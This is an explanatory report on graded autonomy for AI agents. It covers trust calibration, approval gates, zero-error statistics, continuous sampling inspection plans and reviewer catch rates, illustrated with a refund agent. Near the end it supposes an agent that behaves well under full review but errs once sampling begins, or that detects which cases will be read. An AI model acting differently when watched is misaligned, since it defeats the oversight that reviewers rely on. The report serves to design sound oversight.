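# Graded autonomy and trust calibration: human over-reliance on AI agents that have passed approval gates

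## Approval gates, graded autonomy and calibrated trust

Under graded autonomy, supervisors widen or narrow an AI agent's freedom in steps, according to its record. An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions such as paying a bill or changing a file, whereas a chatbot only answers. Organisations that grade autonomy typically begin by having a person approve every action. If the record is good, they let the agent act first and have a person review its work afterwards, and later the person reviews only a fraction of it. This saves a great deal of labour, but a reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct decisions and hardly any wrong ones may no longer be an effective safeguard.

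Suppose an online clothing shop hands its refund requests to an agent, which reads the customer's message and the order record, decides whether the shop owes a refund, and pays it if so. For the first 300 cases, a clerk checks each decision before any money moves, which is called prior review. The cases are routine, such as torn seams, late parcels and coats in the wrong size, and the clerk finds no errors. The shop had decided beforehand that 300 cases without an error would be enough for the agent to pass the approval gate, a test or review period that an agent must pass before it may act with less supervision.

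The agent now pays refunds on its own, and the clerk reads its decisions the next morning (retrospective review). After three months without problems, the shop moves to sampled review, in which the clerk reads one in twenty decisions, picked at random. Utah's pilot of automated prescription renewals uses the same three phases.

Then the shop starts selling gift cards. A customer returns a coat she bought with a gift card and asks for the refund on her bank card. The shop should refund her to a gift card, because thieves use refunds to bank cards to turn stolen gift cards into cash. But none of the 300 cases involved a gift card. The agent treats the request as an ordinary return and pays £80 to the bank card, and the log entry looks like the thousands around it.

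The clerk now catches few of the agent's errors. If the agent makes forty of these mistaken refunds in a month, about two will land in her sample. If her catch rate, the share of errors in her sample that she notices, is one half, she will notice one. The two are also scattered among a great many correct decisions, so prevalence, the share of reviewed cases that contain an error, is very low by this stage.

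### Trust and reliance

Most of the vocabulary for the clerk's situation is older than language models. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) brings together research on autopilots, process plants and navigation aids. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. For a reviewer, this means expecting the agent to do the task correctly. Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting an output without checking it.

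How much people rely on automation can easily differ from how much they trust it. Lee and See place trust in a chain that runs from beliefs through attitudes and intentions to behaviour, but behaviour also depends on workload, time pressure, the effort of engaging the automation and people's confidence in their own skill. Quick approvals are therefore good evidence of reliance but rather poor evidence of trust, since a clerk with 400 decisions to read before lunch may accept them all while trusting the agent very little.

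Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and the agent's reliability on the task at hand. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capability and distrust when it falls short. They add two properties, resolution and specificity, that a comparison of averages would miss. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in reliability. If an update cut the refund agent's accuracy from 99% to 80% and the clerk's confidence fell by only a point or two, her trust would have poor resolution. Specificity has a functional and a temporal side. A clerk with high functional specificity judges the agent task by task, so she might trust it much less on payments in foreign currency than on torn seams. With low functional specificity, she has one level of trust for the whole agent. Temporal specificity is whether her trust changes with the agent's present condition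 or only with its long-run average.

Narrow approval is a problem of specificity. Say the agent is right on 99.5% of ordinary returns and on 60% of gift-card returns, and that one return in a hundred involves a gift card. Its overall accuracy is then

0.99 × 99.5% + 0.01 × 60% ≈ 99.1%.

A clerk who expects the agent to be right 99% of the time is almost perfectly calibrated to its overall accuracy, but she overestimates its accuracy on gift cards by 39 points. The approval gate could not have revealed this error because it tested the agent on the mix of requests the shop was receiving at the time, while the approval covers any request the shop gives the agent afterward.

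Some of the evidence in Lee and See's review suggests that people may not extend their trust so broadly. In process-control experiments, a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones. Those operators, though, had separate controllers to tell apart and had already encountered the fault. Lee and See note that how specific trust is depends on operators' goals and the information available to them. The refund clerk has one agent with one name and one log format, and nothing has visibly gone wrong. Her trust is probably much less specific, though this is an inference from the set-up and has not been tested experimentally.

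The gate also provides only one kind of evidence. Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the system has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Three hundred clean decisions are mostly evidence of performance. If the clerk had known a little about process, such as that the agent ignores how a customer paid, she could have predicted the trouble on the day the gift cards went on sale. People may also trust the agent more because it belongs to the category of approved agents, just as they trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the title. According to Lee and See, such rule-based expectations help during normal operation but can do harm when the situation departs from it.

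Trust can also reinforce itself, because people may monitor a highly trusted system less often, and their trust can then keep growing despite occasional faults. This happens only if they don't notice the faults, since a bad experience affects trust more than a good one. Trust also holds up better when reliability starts high and declines than when it starts low and improves, and an approval gate is designed to put the good record first.

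Lee and See describe time-series models in which a fault affects trust most strongly at once, and the remaining effect fades exponentially. The models accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. The time constant of this curve measures how quickly trust adjusts to a change in the system. If the clerk's trust adjusts with each decision she reads, then cutting her reading to one decision in twenty makes it adjust twenty times more slowly in calendar time.

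All of this assumes that someone can tell a right decision from a wrong one. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers have applied calibration well beyond the clearly scoped problems it suits. Calibration needs a judge of correctness, a stable reference point, and goals and options that are fixed in advance. Refunds mostly meet these conditions because the shop has a policy, though unusual cases meet them less well. If the shop had no rule for gift cards, there would be no settled answer about whether the agent erred. The clerk's main task would then be to notice the missing rule, which has little to do with how much to trust the agent. The objection is stronger for agents that do research or give strategic advice than for agents that apply rules. Even for refunds, it gives readers of any accuracy figure a reason to ask who decided what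 counted as an error.

### Misuse, disuse and two kinds of error

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) supplied the standard terms for what people do with automation. Use is the operator's voluntary switching on or off of the system. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation. False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because designers set the alarm without considering how rare the condition is.

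Suppose one refund request in a thousand is fraudulent, and a fraud alarm catches 95% of the frauds but also goes off on 5% of honest requests. Over 100,000 requests, it will go off about 5,090 times, and only 95 of those alarms will be real. Since that is fewer than one in fifty, it is understandable if the clerk learns to ignore the alarm.

Parasuraman and Riley use a fourth term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator's role then becomes a by-product of the automation. Someone who spends all day reading the one refund in twenty left over after automation could easily have such a role.

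Over-reliance means accepting the agent's output when it should have been checked or overridden. The term is best used to describe this behaviour without implying a cause. Alberdi et al. (2009) are wary of using it at all, because it can misdescribe why people err and so lead to remedies that fail. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause.

Some narrower terms do imply something about psychology. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its actual reliability and the stakes justify. Checking a dependable system less often is therefore not always complacent, and can be a sensible use of time. Lee and See report the view that some operators who seem lax are close to the best balance between the effort of monitoring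 and the probability of a failure. Habituation is a fall in attention caused by repeated exposure to similar, mostly harmless requests, and it need not involve any opinion about the agent.

Researchers also distinguish omission errors, in which a person misses something the system did not flag, from commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong output. The stage of review affects which error the clerk is likely to make. Under prior review, she sees a proposal to pay £80 to a bank card, with the order record beside it, and she makes a commission error if she approves the proposal when it is wrong. By the sampled stage, the agent may flag doubtful cases for her, and she will make omission errors if she assumes unflagged cases are fine. An experiment on commission errors alone therefore has limited bearing on sampled review.

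### How designers grade autonomy

Dividing autonomy into levels goes back to 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels for people controlling undersea robots remotely. In the version researchers now usually quote, the human does everything at level one. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level six it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time, and at level seven it acts and then informs the human. At level ten it acts and ignores the human. Moving the refund agent from review before it acts to review afterward is roughly a step from level five to level seven.

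Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens later developed a refinement that separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A system can be highly automated in one function and barely in another. Lee and See argue that this matters for trust, because people can observe a system that gathers information whether or not they rely on it, but can observe a system that carries out actions only while they are relying on it. This is a fair argument for widening an agent's freedom in steps, since a little reliance produces the observations that might justify more.

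In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade autonomy by the role left to the user. They treat it as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They also distinguish it from agency, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that runs all day without supervision but has only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. The clothing shop raised its agent's autonomy when it cut back review. If it also let the agent send out replacement goods, it would raise the agent's agency, and the 300 cases would have no bearing on that change either.

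Applied to refunds, the five roles would look something like this.

| User's role | What the clerk does |
|---|---|
| Operator | Decides each refund herself and calls on the agent for help, such as a summary of the order |
| Collaborator | Shares the queue with the agent and can take over any of its cases |
| Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks, and can request changes, while the agent runs the queue |
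| Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs sign-off on a consequential action, such as a refund above £200 |
| Observer | Can read the activity log and switch the agent off |

Prior review of every refund is stricter than the approver's role in this scheme. Retrospective and sampled review are closest to the observer's role, although a clerk who can reverse a payment has more power than an observer. The roles are also coarse, since a clerk who reads every log entry and a clerk who reads one in twenty are both observers. A level describes what the person can do, not whether she does it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang list rubber-stamping by disengaged approvers as an unsolved problem, and their proposed certificates of autonomy would need renewal whenever an agent's tools or environment changed.

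### Meaningful oversight

Oversight is meaningful only if the reviewer sees the relevant evidence, would notice an error, and can change the outcome in time.

The refund clerk needs to know how the customer paid. If her screen shows only the item, the date and the amount, being careful won't make up for the missing information. Developers of other agents also often provide less than a reviewer needs. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate scientific research. They found that code had been released for 83% of the systems, but the random seeds or execution traces a reviewer needs to reproduce a run had been released for 38%.

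If the refund clerk wrongly pays out £80, the shop may be able to recover it the next morning, though probably not from a thief who has emptied the account. An agent that sends emails or deletes files may leave nothing to recover. The observer in Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scheme fails this part of the test by design, because she can stop all further activity but cannot change the task in progress.

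Whether the reviewer would notice an error is the hardest part to establish, because when prevalence is low there are few errors to learn from. Organisations usually do have an approval log, and it is tempting to treat it as the proof. Suppose the log records that the clerk reviewed 1,000 decisions and rejected four. Assuming that she never rejects a correct one,

rejections = decisions reviewed × prevalence × catch rate.

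Four rejections in 1,000 refunds could mean that the agent is wrong 0.4% of the time and the clerk catches every error. They could also mean that the agent is wrong 4% of the time and the clerk catches one error in ten, so that she has approved 36 bad refunds. From the log, the shop can calculate only the product of the agent's error rate and the clerk's catch rate. If there are no rejections, the agent may be faultless or the clerk may have stopped reading. Timestamps help a little, since two seconds per decision is too short for careful reading, but a full minute does not prove that the clerk read carefully. To estimate the two rates separately, the shop needs information from outside the log. It could have a second person decide the same cases without seeing the first verdict, or it could plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real cases and count how many the clerk stops.

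## What passing a gate and sampling later cases can prove

The shop could not use the approval log to separate the agent's error rate from the clerk's catch rate. Even if the clerk noticed every error, the shop would know less about its agent than 300 clean cases suggest. The shop can calculate how much less with elementary probability.

### Three hundred cases without an error

Suppose an agent gets each case wrong with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets n cases in a row right with probability (1 − p)^n. An agent that errs once in 1,000 cases has a 74% chance of getting through 300 without an error. One that errs once in 200 still has a 22% chance, and one that errs once in 100 has about a 5% chance. A clean run of 300 cases therefore screens out agents that err once in 100 cases fairly well, but it does little to distinguish an agent that errs once in 1,000 from one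 that errs once in 200.

Statisticians turn this around and ask how large p could be before a clean run had less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the negative natural logarithm of 0.05 (2.996), rounded up. For 300 cases the exact limit is 0.99%, so a run without errors is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 1%.

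Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/n shortcut to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has performed a new operation 50 times without a death can only put an upper limit of about 6% on the death rate. The limit is inversely proportional to the number of cases, so demonstrating a very low error rate takes many cases. The shop would need 3,000 cases without an error to bring the limit down to 0.1%, and 30,000 to reach 0.01%.

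The limit is also a poor forecast. If the shop had begun by treating every error rate as equally likely, its expected error rate after 300 clean cases would be 1/302, or 0.33%. Another common neutral starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.17%. A shop that budgeted for losses at a 1% error rate would set aside at least three times the expected loss on either estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* criticizes 95% limits in general for this, and recommends starting from what one already knows, since "it is better to be candid than conservative". For the refund agent, that might include its record at other shops.

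A run of 300 clean cases is also weaker evidence if the shop restarts the count after each error, because every agent that is sometimes right will eventually pass. An agent that errs in 1% of cases will need about 1,940 cases on average. The shop should therefore keep the failed attempts in the record.

An error rate calculated at the moment of passing is too low on average, even when it includes the failures, because the count stops just after a good stretch. Decrouez and Robinson measured this bias by simulation in *Bias-Corrected Estimation in Continuous Sampling Plans*, while working on Australia's border inspections. Passing required 50 clean items in a row. When the true error rate was 1%, the rate calculated at the end of the clean run averaged 0.71%. If the inspectors kept sampling and calculated the rate after the next failure, it averaged 1.22%, because the count then stopped just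 after a bad item. The paper derives corrections that remove most of the bias.

If the clerk notices only a share d of the errors she reads, rather than all of them, a clean log of n cases limits only the rate of errors she would have noticed. The limit on the agent's overall error rate becomes roughly 3/(nd). With d at one half, a clean log of the 300 cases cannot rule out an error rate of about 2%.

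### Requests the gate never included

All of this applies to requests like the 300, handled by the same agent. Suppose gift-card returns, which did not exist when the agent passed, grow to 2% of requests. The shop has no evidence about them, so the agent could be getting every one of them wrong. The upper limit for all requests together is then

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 100% = 2.98%,

about three times the original figure. If the agent gets 40% of the gift-card returns wrong, the limit is 1.78%.

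These sums are pessimistic because they add the errors on gift cards to the upper limit for ordinary returns. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. Suppose the 300 cases fall into ten equally common kinds, with 30 cases of each. Thirty clean cases of one kind are consistent with an error rate of up to about 10% for that kind. Averaging the ten limits gives 10% for the agent as a whole, although pooling the same 300 cases gives 1%. The 1% limit is the right one for total losses, but a manager who wants to know about late parcels has only 30 relevant cases, so she needs the 10% limit.

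The gate would probably have exposed the problem if gift cards had been on sale at the time. At 2% of requests, about six of the 300 cases would have involved one, and an agent that gets 40% of them wrong has less than a 5% chance of getting all six right. A gate of this size is much weaker against rarer kinds of request, since a kind that makes up a thousandth of requests has a 74% chance of not appearing in 300 cases. The obvious remedy is a separate gate for each new kind. If the clerk read every gift-card refund until she had seen 59 without an error, the upper limit on the error rate for gift cards would be 5%.

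A change to the agent has a similar effect. If the vendor replaces the underlying language model or the shop rewrites the agent's instructions, the 300 cases are evidence about a system that no longer exists. If the change is small, they may still be a reason for optimism, but the count of cases, n in 3/n, restarts at zero.

### What a sample detects

Once the shop has moved to sampled review, it has to find such problems through the clerk's reading. Call the share of decisions she reads s. An error reaches her with probability s, and she notices it with probability d if it does, so each error has a probability sd of coming to light. The mean number of errors up to and including the first one she notices is

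1/(sd).

The table uses s = 5%, the shop's rate of one in twenty. The last column is based on the forty mistaken refunds the shop might see in a month.

| Catch rate d | Mean errors up to and including the first noticed | Errors needed for a 95% chance of noticing at least one | Chance of noticing none of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 | 66 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 119 | 36% |
| 0.14 | 143 | 427 | 76% |

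At £80 a refund, the shop would lose on average about £1,800 by the time a very good reviewer noticed the problem, and about £11,400 by the time the worst of the three did. Experiments are needed to find the catch rate of real reviewers.

The formula does not include the agent's error rate. A worse agent makes the same number of errors on average before one is found, but it reaches its fortieth error sooner. If the agent issues forty bad refunds a month, a clerk who catches half of those she checks will take about a month on average to find one. If it issues four a month, she will take about ten months. Rare errors can therefore go undetected for a long time under sampling, though the average total damage before discovery is the same if each error costs the same.

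Since s and d enter only as a product, doubling the sample catches no more errors if it also halves the clerk's catch rate, which could easily happen if she has to read twice as many decisions in the same hour. Duffuaa and Khan (2005), in *Impact of inspection errors on the performance measures*, criticise earlier work on factory inspection for treating inspectors' error rates as fixed when they vary with fatigue and the time allowed. Lee and Hong (2011), in *A Sampling Inspection Plan with Human Error*, designed a plan in which the inspector's error rate depends on how long an inspection takes. A shop that chooses a sampling rate therefore also needs to decide how many minutes to allow for each case.

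### Measuring errors and preventing them

Suppose the shop handles 10,000 refunds a month and the agent gets 1% wrong. The clerk reads 500 of them, so her sample will contain about five of the roughly 100 errors. If she notices all five, the shop will estimate the error rate at 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%. This estimate is rough but useful. Its precision depends mainly on the number of cases she reads, so reading 500 out of 100,000 would give nearly the same precision.

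The same reading does very little to prevent errors. The clerk corrects five and the other 95 stand. If she notices only half of the errors she reads, she corrects two or three, and the shop also underestimates the error rate by half. Sampling protects customers and the shop mostly through what the shop does after she finds errors, such as repairing the agent or going back to reading everything.

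Acceptance sampling is an old method that uses a sample to decide whether to accept or reject a whole batch. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) borrows it from the US military, which used it to judge equipment on delivery. A sampling plan sets how many items to inspect, how to choose them and how many defects lead to rejection. In double sampling, the inspector takes a small sample and then a second one only if the first is inconclusive, which saves work when quality is good.

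The shop could hold each day's refunds overnight, have the clerk read 20 out of 400, and release the batch if she finds nothing wrong. If the agent errs in 10% of cases, a clerk who catches every error she reads would release the batch on about 12% of days. At an error rate of 1%, she would release it, with any errors it contains, on 82% of days. Holding batches therefore protects well against a sudden collapse in accuracy but poorly against a low, steady error rate. It also gives up instant refunds, which may have been the reason for using an agent.

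### Dodge's plan of 1943

Refunds arrive one at a time, like goods on a production line, and a batch is a somewhat artificial unit for either. In 1943 Harold Dodge published an inspection plan for such continuous streams, now called CSP-1. It is a scheme of graded review in all but name, and its rules, as set out by Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, are short:

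1. Inspect every item until i in a row are free of defects.
2. Then inspect only a fraction f of items. On finding a defect, return at once to inspecting everything.

The mathematics requires a stable process, in which each item is defective with the same probability p, independently of the rest. Write q for 1 − p. Full inspection then lasts for (1 − q^i)/(p q^i) items on average, and sampling lasts for 1/(fp) items before the inspector finds a defect. Dividing the number of items inspected in an average cycle by the total number gives the fraction inspected in the long run:

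F = f / (f + (1 − f) q^i).

If the inspector corrects every defect she finds, the outgoing error rate, meaning defects that get through as a share of all items, is

p (1 − F).

Suppose an agent gets 1% of refunds wrong, i = 100, f = 5%, and the clerk catches every error in the refunds she reads. She reads every refund for an average of 173 cases, then samples for an average of 2,000 cases, of which she reads 100. Over the long run she reads 12.6% of refunds and catches about one error in eight, so the wrong refunds she misses make up 0.87% of all refunds.

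Dodge designed the plan mainly to protect against bad production. If the agent got 5% of refunds wrong, it would rarely manage 100 clean cases in a row, so the clerk would read 90% of its decisions. Only 0.51% of refunds would be wrong after review, fewer than with the better agent. With these settings, the error rate after review never exceeds about 1.5%, whatever the agent's own error rate. Dodge called this ceiling the average outgoing quality limit. The rate reaches it when the agent gets about 2.5% of refunds wrong.

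The ceiling depends on the share d of errors that the clerk notices when she reads a case. The scheme responds as though the agent's error rate were dp, so q^i in the formula for F becomes (1 − dp)^i. She corrects only the errors she notices, so the outgoing error rate is p(1 − dF).

| Agent's error rate | Catch rate | Share of refunds read | Wrong refunds after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 12.6% | 0.87% |
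| 1% | 0.5 | 8.0% | 0.96% |
| 1% | 0.14 | 5.7% | 0.99% |
| 5% | 1 | 89.9% | 0.51% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 39.8% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 0.14 | 9.6% | 4.9% |

A poor reviewer makes the scheme relax sooner. If the clerk catches only half of the errors and the agent errs in 1% of cases, full review ends after an average of 130 cases instead of 173, because the errors she misses don't restart the count. Sampling then lasts for 4,000 cases instead of 2,000. She reads fewer refunds and misses half of the errors in them, so the share of errors she stops falls from 12.6% to 4.0%.

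The damage is much worse with the agent that errs 5% of the time. A perfect clerk would keep this agent under almost constant review. A clerk who catches half of its errors leaves it under sampling most of the time and lets through eight times as many wrong refunds as the perfect clerk. There is also no longer a useful ceiling on the errors that get through, since this clerk would miss half of them even if he read every refund. Anyone watching only the share of refunds under review would see the clerk's workload fall and might conclude that the agent was doing well.

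Designers of factory plans have known for decades that inspectors make mistakes, but they typically still assume perfect inspection, according to Lee and Hong. Those who do allow for mistakes tend to assume fairly low error rates. Duffuaa and Khan varied their inspectors' error probabilities between 1% and 15%, so even their worst inspector was far better than a clerk who misses half. Research on visual inspection goes back to the early twentieth century, but according to See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, nobody had examined how reliable it was for nuclear-weapon parts until Sandia National Laboratories ran an experiment.

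Dodge also considered how fast the plan would react to a sudden change. If the error rate jumps to p', the probability that a perfect inspector finds nothing in the next N items is (1 − fp')^N. Suppose the agent was almost faultless until gift cards went on sale and now gets 2% of all refunds wrong. With f = 5%, it takes about 3,000 refunds for the clerk to have a 95% chance of finding an error. If she catches only half of the errors she reads, it takes about 6,000.

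### More stages

Hryniewicz thinks the weakest point of CSP-1 is its return to full inspection after a single defect, which disrupts the organisation of work. In 1951, Dodge and Mary Torrey proposed a more lenient version, CSP-2, in which sampling continues after one defect and full inspection resumes only if another is found within the next k items inspected. This is risky with a fallible reviewer, because she must notice two errors fairly close together before full inspection resumes.

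In 1955 Gerald Lieberman and Herbert Solomon added further levels of sampling. After a clean run at one level, the inspector moves to a lower sampling rate, and after a defect she moves back up one level. In later "tightened" versions, she returns to full inspection after a defect. The shop's three phases also reduce inspection in steps, but the shop never said what would make it increase inspection again, and without such a rule none of these guarantees applies.

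Australia has used a scheme of this kind for imported food. In the version Decrouez and Robinson describe for higher-risk foods, inspectors check every consignment until five in a row pass, then 25% until another 20 have passed, and 5% after that. If any consignment fails, they return to checking every one. By the zero-error formula, five clean consignments are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%, and 25 with a rate of up to 11%. The initial run proves very little, so the scheme's safety depends on inspectors finding later failures and acting on them. Decrouez and Robinson assume that inspectors detect every failure. They concede that this is unlikely in practice, but believe their conclusions are robust to it. That may well be true of their correction for stopping when the results look good, but if inspectors miss half of the failures, the estimated failure rate will still be half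 of what it should be.

The CSP-1 formulas give long-run averages, so they are also less reliable over short runs. In simulations with error rates of 0.5%, 1% and 5%, Mayureesawan found that the formulas were very good approximations once a production run reached 2,000 items. A shop with a few hundred refunds a year can't count on its results matching them closely.

### What the calculations take for granted

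Random selection is the easiest condition to arrange. The shop can give every refund a 5% chance of being checked, or pick one at random from each group of twenty in turn. Taking every twentieth refund is also common, but it can mislead if refunds vary in a regular cycle. The list the clerk samples from matters as much as how she picks from it. If she samples from refunds the agent has paid, she will never see the customers it wrongly refused. She may well find more errors by picking cases that look odd, and that can be a good use of her time. But the shop can't calculate the agent's overall error rate from those cases unless it knows how likely she was to pick each one.

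Independence is harder to defend for software. In *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, Derman, Johns and Lieberman define a process as in control when every item has the same probability of being defective and the items are independent of one another. But an agent that misunderstands gift cards will probably misunderstand them repeatedly. Similarly, fifty almost identical late-parcel cases in the gate are not fifty separate tests. If the 300 cases amounted to only 30 distinct situations, the upper limit would be nearer 10% than 1%.

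The 1/(sd) formula still holds when errors come in clumps, as long as the shop selects each case separately and the clerk has the same chance of noticing each error. That last condition often fails. If she notices 90% of wrong amounts but only 10% of wrong payment methods, 200 payment errors will occur on average before she notices one. If the two kinds are equally common, her average catch rate is 50%, and using that rate in the formula would give 40 errors instead of 200. If her screen doesn't show the payment method at all, she won't notice payment errors at any sampling rate. The shop can use seeded errors to measure d, but only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

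Adding reviewers does not always catch more errors. *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* (Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini, 2025) considers plans in which several fallible inspectors judge an item and a majority can decide. If three clerks each notice half of the errors, independently of one another, a majority will also notice half. If each notices 14%, a majority will notice about 5%. It is better to let a single objection stop a refund. Two clerks who each catch half of the errors will then catch three-quarters between them, though they will also raise more false alarms. But if both clerks work from the same incomplete screen, they will miss the same errors.

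Finally, the agent has to behave the same way whether or not anyone is checking. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that CSP-1 still guarantees a ceiling on outgoing errors when the process is unstable, though a different one from Dodge's. With i = 100 and f = 5%, it is 15.8%, about ten times the ceiling for a stable process. That figure comes from a process that produces 100 good items under full inspection and only bad ones once sampling begins. On average, the first bad item the inspector catches is the twentieth, so 19 of the 120 items slip through. Hryniewicz reports that critics consider such conditions hardly realistic, since they amount to an omniscient "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector.

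A milder version can arise unintentionally. If the shop waits until the agent has passed its gate before launching new products, difficult cases will arrive just as the shop relaxes its review. The same will happen if it runs the gate in a quiet month and begins sampling before Christmas.

Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz published a plan in 1945 that does not need a stable process. Girshick (1948), in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*, describes a version that the shop could apply to successive lots of 2,000 refunds. The clerk would read one refund chosen at random from each group of twenty, and if she found a second error, she would read the rest of the lot. If she made no mistakes, at most 1.9% of refunds would be wrong after review on average, however the errors were arranged. Girshick adds that an adversary could still bunch the errors together, so that a good average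 hid some very bad stretches. The US Census Bureau was already using a related plan to control errors in coding and card punching, which is clerical work fairly similar to handling refunds.

A software agent might behave differently on the cases a person will read if it could tell which ones they were. The shop can prevent the agent from knowing by drawing the sample after it has acted. Hiding the stage of review is harder, because under prior review every payment waits for the clerk's approval.

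## Theories of why people check reliable systems less

So far the catch rate, d, has been a fixed number that the shop might measure. But there are good reasons to think that it falls as the agent's record improves. A sensible reviewer who knows that errors are rare needs stronger evidence before she objects. She may also judge, perhaps correctly, that checking a reliable agent is a poor use of her time. And her attention is limited, so she may tire or lose focus even when she intends to check carefully. These explanations could all apply to the same reviewer at once, but they differ on which errors she will miss and what would help her catch them.

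### Rare errors raise the threshold for objecting

Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from radar research in the 1950s, describes how people decide from uncertain evidence whether something is there. Suppose each refund the clerk reads leaves her with some degree of suspicion. Her suspicion averages 0 for correct refunds and 2 for wrong ones, and in both cases it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d' (pronounced "d-prime"), so here d' = 2.

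The symbols d' and d look similar but measure different things. d' measures how well the evidence separates wrong refunds from correct ones. The catch rate d, here the share of wrong refunds the clerk objects to, depends on d' and on how suspicious she has to be before she objects.

An ideal reviewer objects when letting the refund through has the higher expected cost. Let p be the prevalence of errors, M the cost of missing one, and F the cost of a false alarm, meaning an objection to a correct refund. She should then object if her level of suspicion is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong refund as from a correct one, where

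β = ((1 − p)/p) × (F/M).

On the scale of suspicion, her threshold is d'/2 + ln(β)/d'. Her catch rate is the share of wrong refunds above it:

d = Φ(d'/2 − ln(β)/d'),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

If misses and false alarms are equally bad and 10% of refunds are wrong, β is 9 and the threshold is 2.10, a little above the average for wrong refunds. She catches 46% of the errors. If only 1% are wrong, β rises to 99 and the threshold to 3.30, and she catches only 10% of the errors, even though her eyesight, effort and knowledge of the refund policy haven't changed.

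A reviewer can let nine errors in ten through and still be ideal, if missed errors and false alarms are equally bad. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 refunds are wrong. She catches about ten of the errors and objects to about five correct refunds, which makes 95 mistakes. With her old threshold, she would have caught 46 errors but raised about 178 false alarms, for a total of 231 mistakes. Approving everything unread would have produced 100 mistakes, so her review adds very little at this prevalence.

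Misses and false alarms usually aren't equally bad. To keep the catch rate at 46% when prevalence falls from 10% to 1%, β has to stay at 9, which means a miss must count 11 times as much as a false alarm. The table gives the weights for other cases.

| Prevalence | Catch rate with equal costs | Weight on a miss needed to catch 46% | Weight on a miss needed to catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 1 | 16 |
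| 1% | 10% | 11 | 174 |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 111 | 1,754 |

Because d' is still 2, catching 90% of errors also means objecting to about 24% of correct refunds, whatever the prevalence. Catching more errors without raising more false alarms requires better evidence.

If a wrong refund costs the shop £80 and a needless query costs £4, a miss counts 20 times as much. The ideal reviewer then catches 92% of errors at a prevalence of 10%, 58% at 1% and 17% at 0.1%. So a weight on misses that is adequate at the approval gate can be much too low a year later, after the agent has improved. The clerk's weights may also differ from the shop's, because an objection delays a customer and may annoy a manager, while a miss will probably never be discovered.

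This changes one of the results for sampled review. With a fixed catch rate d, the average number of errors up to and including the first one noticed, 1/(sd), did not depend on how often the agent erred. If d falls as errors become rarer, that number rises, so a more reliable agent makes more errors before anyone notices one. For the ideal reviewer with equal costs who reads one refund in twenty, the average is 43 when 10% of refunds are wrong, 206 when 1% are, and about 2,800 when 0.1% are.

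Experiments have found that people catch a smaller share of targets when targets are rare, but this could happen even if people don't behave like the ideal reviewer. Signal detection theory assumes that the reviewer knows the prevalence and the costs, and that every refund gives her evidence of the same quality. A real clerk can choose whether to open the customer's order history, so her sensitivity (d') depends partly on that choice.

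### When checking less is reasonable

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to how researchers used the word "complacency". Experimenters had mostly inferred it from missed failures, but someone watching several things must sometimes look away from each, so even a person who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, summarise the argument that complacency means looking too seldom, and that researchers can't show this without first specifying how often an optimal monitor would look. Moray later distinguished complacent monitoring from "eutectic" monitoring, which is about right, and "sceptical" monitoring, which is excessive. He and Inagaki also thought the charge of complacency unfair, writing that the behaviour may be "the fault of poor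 systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

As a rough benchmark, suppose a thorough check takes £1 of the refund clerk's time and catches half of the agent's errors, each of which would lose the shop £80. If the agent errs with probability p, a check saves p × 0.5 × £80 on average, which is more than £1 only if p is above 2.5%. At an error rate of 1%, a check saves an average of £0.40, so the clerk saves the shop money by skimming.

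That sum leaves out what a check can reveal about the agent. Forty mistaken gift-card refunds a month cost £3,200, so if one check in a thousand exposes the fault a month earlier, that benefit alone is worth an average of £3.20 per check. Whether the skimming clerk is complacent depends heavily on how likely the shop thinks such a fault is, which she may not know.

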